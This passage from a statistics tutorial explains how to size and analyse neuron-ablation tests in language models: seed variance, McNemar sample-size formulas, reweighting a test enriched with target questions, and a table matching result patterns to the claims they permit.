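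This interval reflects how results vary across training runs scored on the same questions, whereas the earlier ±7.3 reflects how they vary across questions put to one model. Adding questions will not reduce the differences between seeds, and having only 160 date questions will still limit precision however many seeds are trained.

Papers often report a standard deviation over seeds, which readers can easily mistake for a confidence interval. When Griffiths and Musolesi removed the Agent neurons from Pythia-160M, the Agent score changed by −1.5 ± 1.1, where 1.1 is the standard deviation over five seeds. The 95% confidence interval is −1.5 ± 1.4, which barely excludes zero.

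If the researcher studies a single finished model and the ablated model always gives the same answers, random seeds don't affect the result. But many models generate text partly at random, so some answers change between runs even without an ablation. The researcher can measure how many by running the intact model twice and comparing the answers.

### How many questions a test needs

The researcher should work out the number of questions before the ablation. *McNemar's Test Sample Size Calculator* gives a formula for paired answers that Connor published in 1987:

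n = ( z_α/2 · √f + z_β · √(f − δ²) )² / δ²

Here f is the fraction of answers expected to flip, and δ is the smallest drop the researcher wants to detect, also as a fraction. For a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting the drop, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84. To detect a 5-point drop when 15% of answers flip,

n = (1.96 × √0.15 + 0.84 × √0.1475)² / 0.0025 ≈ 470

A more general formula in Miller gives almost the same number. If dates make up 8% of a natural sample, the researcher would need about 5,900 questions to get 470 about dates. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the drop, so detecting a drop of 2.5 points would take almost 1,900 date questions, or about 23,500 questions in all.

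With 160 date questions and the same rate of flips, the smallest drop a researcher could reliably detect is 8.6 points. Griffiths and Musolesi's semantic-role test appears to have had 41 Time questions, for which the smallest detectable drop is about 17 points. They reported losses of 2.4 to 4.9 points.

These numbers are for the target change alone. To detect a 5-point difference between the target and off-target changes, the researcher also has to allow for error in the off-target change. With 1,840 other questions, of which 5.5% flip, the researcher needs about 520 date questions instead of 470.

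The easiest way to improve the test is to use a larger share of questions from the target subset. With 1,000 date questions and 1,000 others, the test would be no larger, but the interval for D would shrink from ±7.3 to ±3.2 if the rates of loss and gain stayed the same. The extra date questions should resemble the natural ones, because if they all came from three templates, the estimate would be precise only for those templates.

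A plain average over the new test would be wrong as an overall score, because half the questions would now be about dates. It would show a drop of 9.2 points. The researcher has to restore the natural shares:

Δ_overall = 0.08 × (−17.5) + 0.92 × (−1.0) = −2.3

The standard error needs the same weights:

SE_overall = √( (0.08 × SE_target)² + (0.92 × SE_off)² )

The overall interval widens slightly, from ±1.2 to ±1.4, because the test now has fewer off-target questions. This seems acceptable, since the test of specialisation becomes much more precise.

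When a model's answers are partly random, researchers can also get more information from each question by asking it several times and averaging the scores. In Miller's example with 198 questions, asking each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. For multiple-choice questions, researchers can instead score the probability the model gives to the right answer, which removes this randomness. Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, because this changes the behaviour under study and can even make the scores more variable.

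### Which claim each result permits

In this model, removing the 40 neurons lowers accuracy on dates by roughly 10 to 25 points, much more than on other questions, and no control group is nearly as selective. The neurons are therefore specialised for dates, though not exclusively, since they also seem to play a smaller part in telling the time.

This table shows which claims other results would permit. "No change" means that the result passed an equivalence test, and the control column gives the effect of removing comparable neurons.

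| Target | Off-target | Control groups | Overall | Permitted claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large drop | No change | Little effect | Slight drop | The neurons are specialised for the target, among the abilities tested |
| Large drop | Clearly smaller drop | Little effect | Drop | The neurons matter more for the target, but not only for it |
| Large drop | Equally large drop | Little effect | Large drop | The neurons are important but not specialised |
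| Large drop | Smaller drop | The same pattern | Drop | The target questions are easy to disrupt, and these neurons are nothing special |
| Drop | Gain | Little effect | No change or a rise | The model needs the neurons for the target, and they interfere with other answers |
| No change | Drop | Little effect | Drop | The neurons matter for something other than the target |
| No change | No change | Little effect | No change | The model can do without the neurons on this test, perhaps because it has backups |
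| Wide interval, or a score near the floor | Any | Any | Any | The test can't settle whether the neurons are specialised |

A paper on such a test should report:

- the claim, the target subset and any equivalence margin, and whether the researchers fixed them before the ablation
- how they picked the neurons, how many they removed, and what replaced the activations
- for every subset, the number of questions, the chance level, the score before ablation, and the answers lost and gained
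- the difference between the target and off-target changes, with an interval that allows for questions sharing a passage
- the number of control groups, how they were matched, and the same difference for each
- every subset scored, including those with no effect, and the correction for multiple tests
- the result for each seed
- the overall change, with the weights behind it
- the intact and ablated models' answers to each question, so that others can run paired tests (Chandrahas had only total scores for the nine models and had to use a weaker unpaired one)
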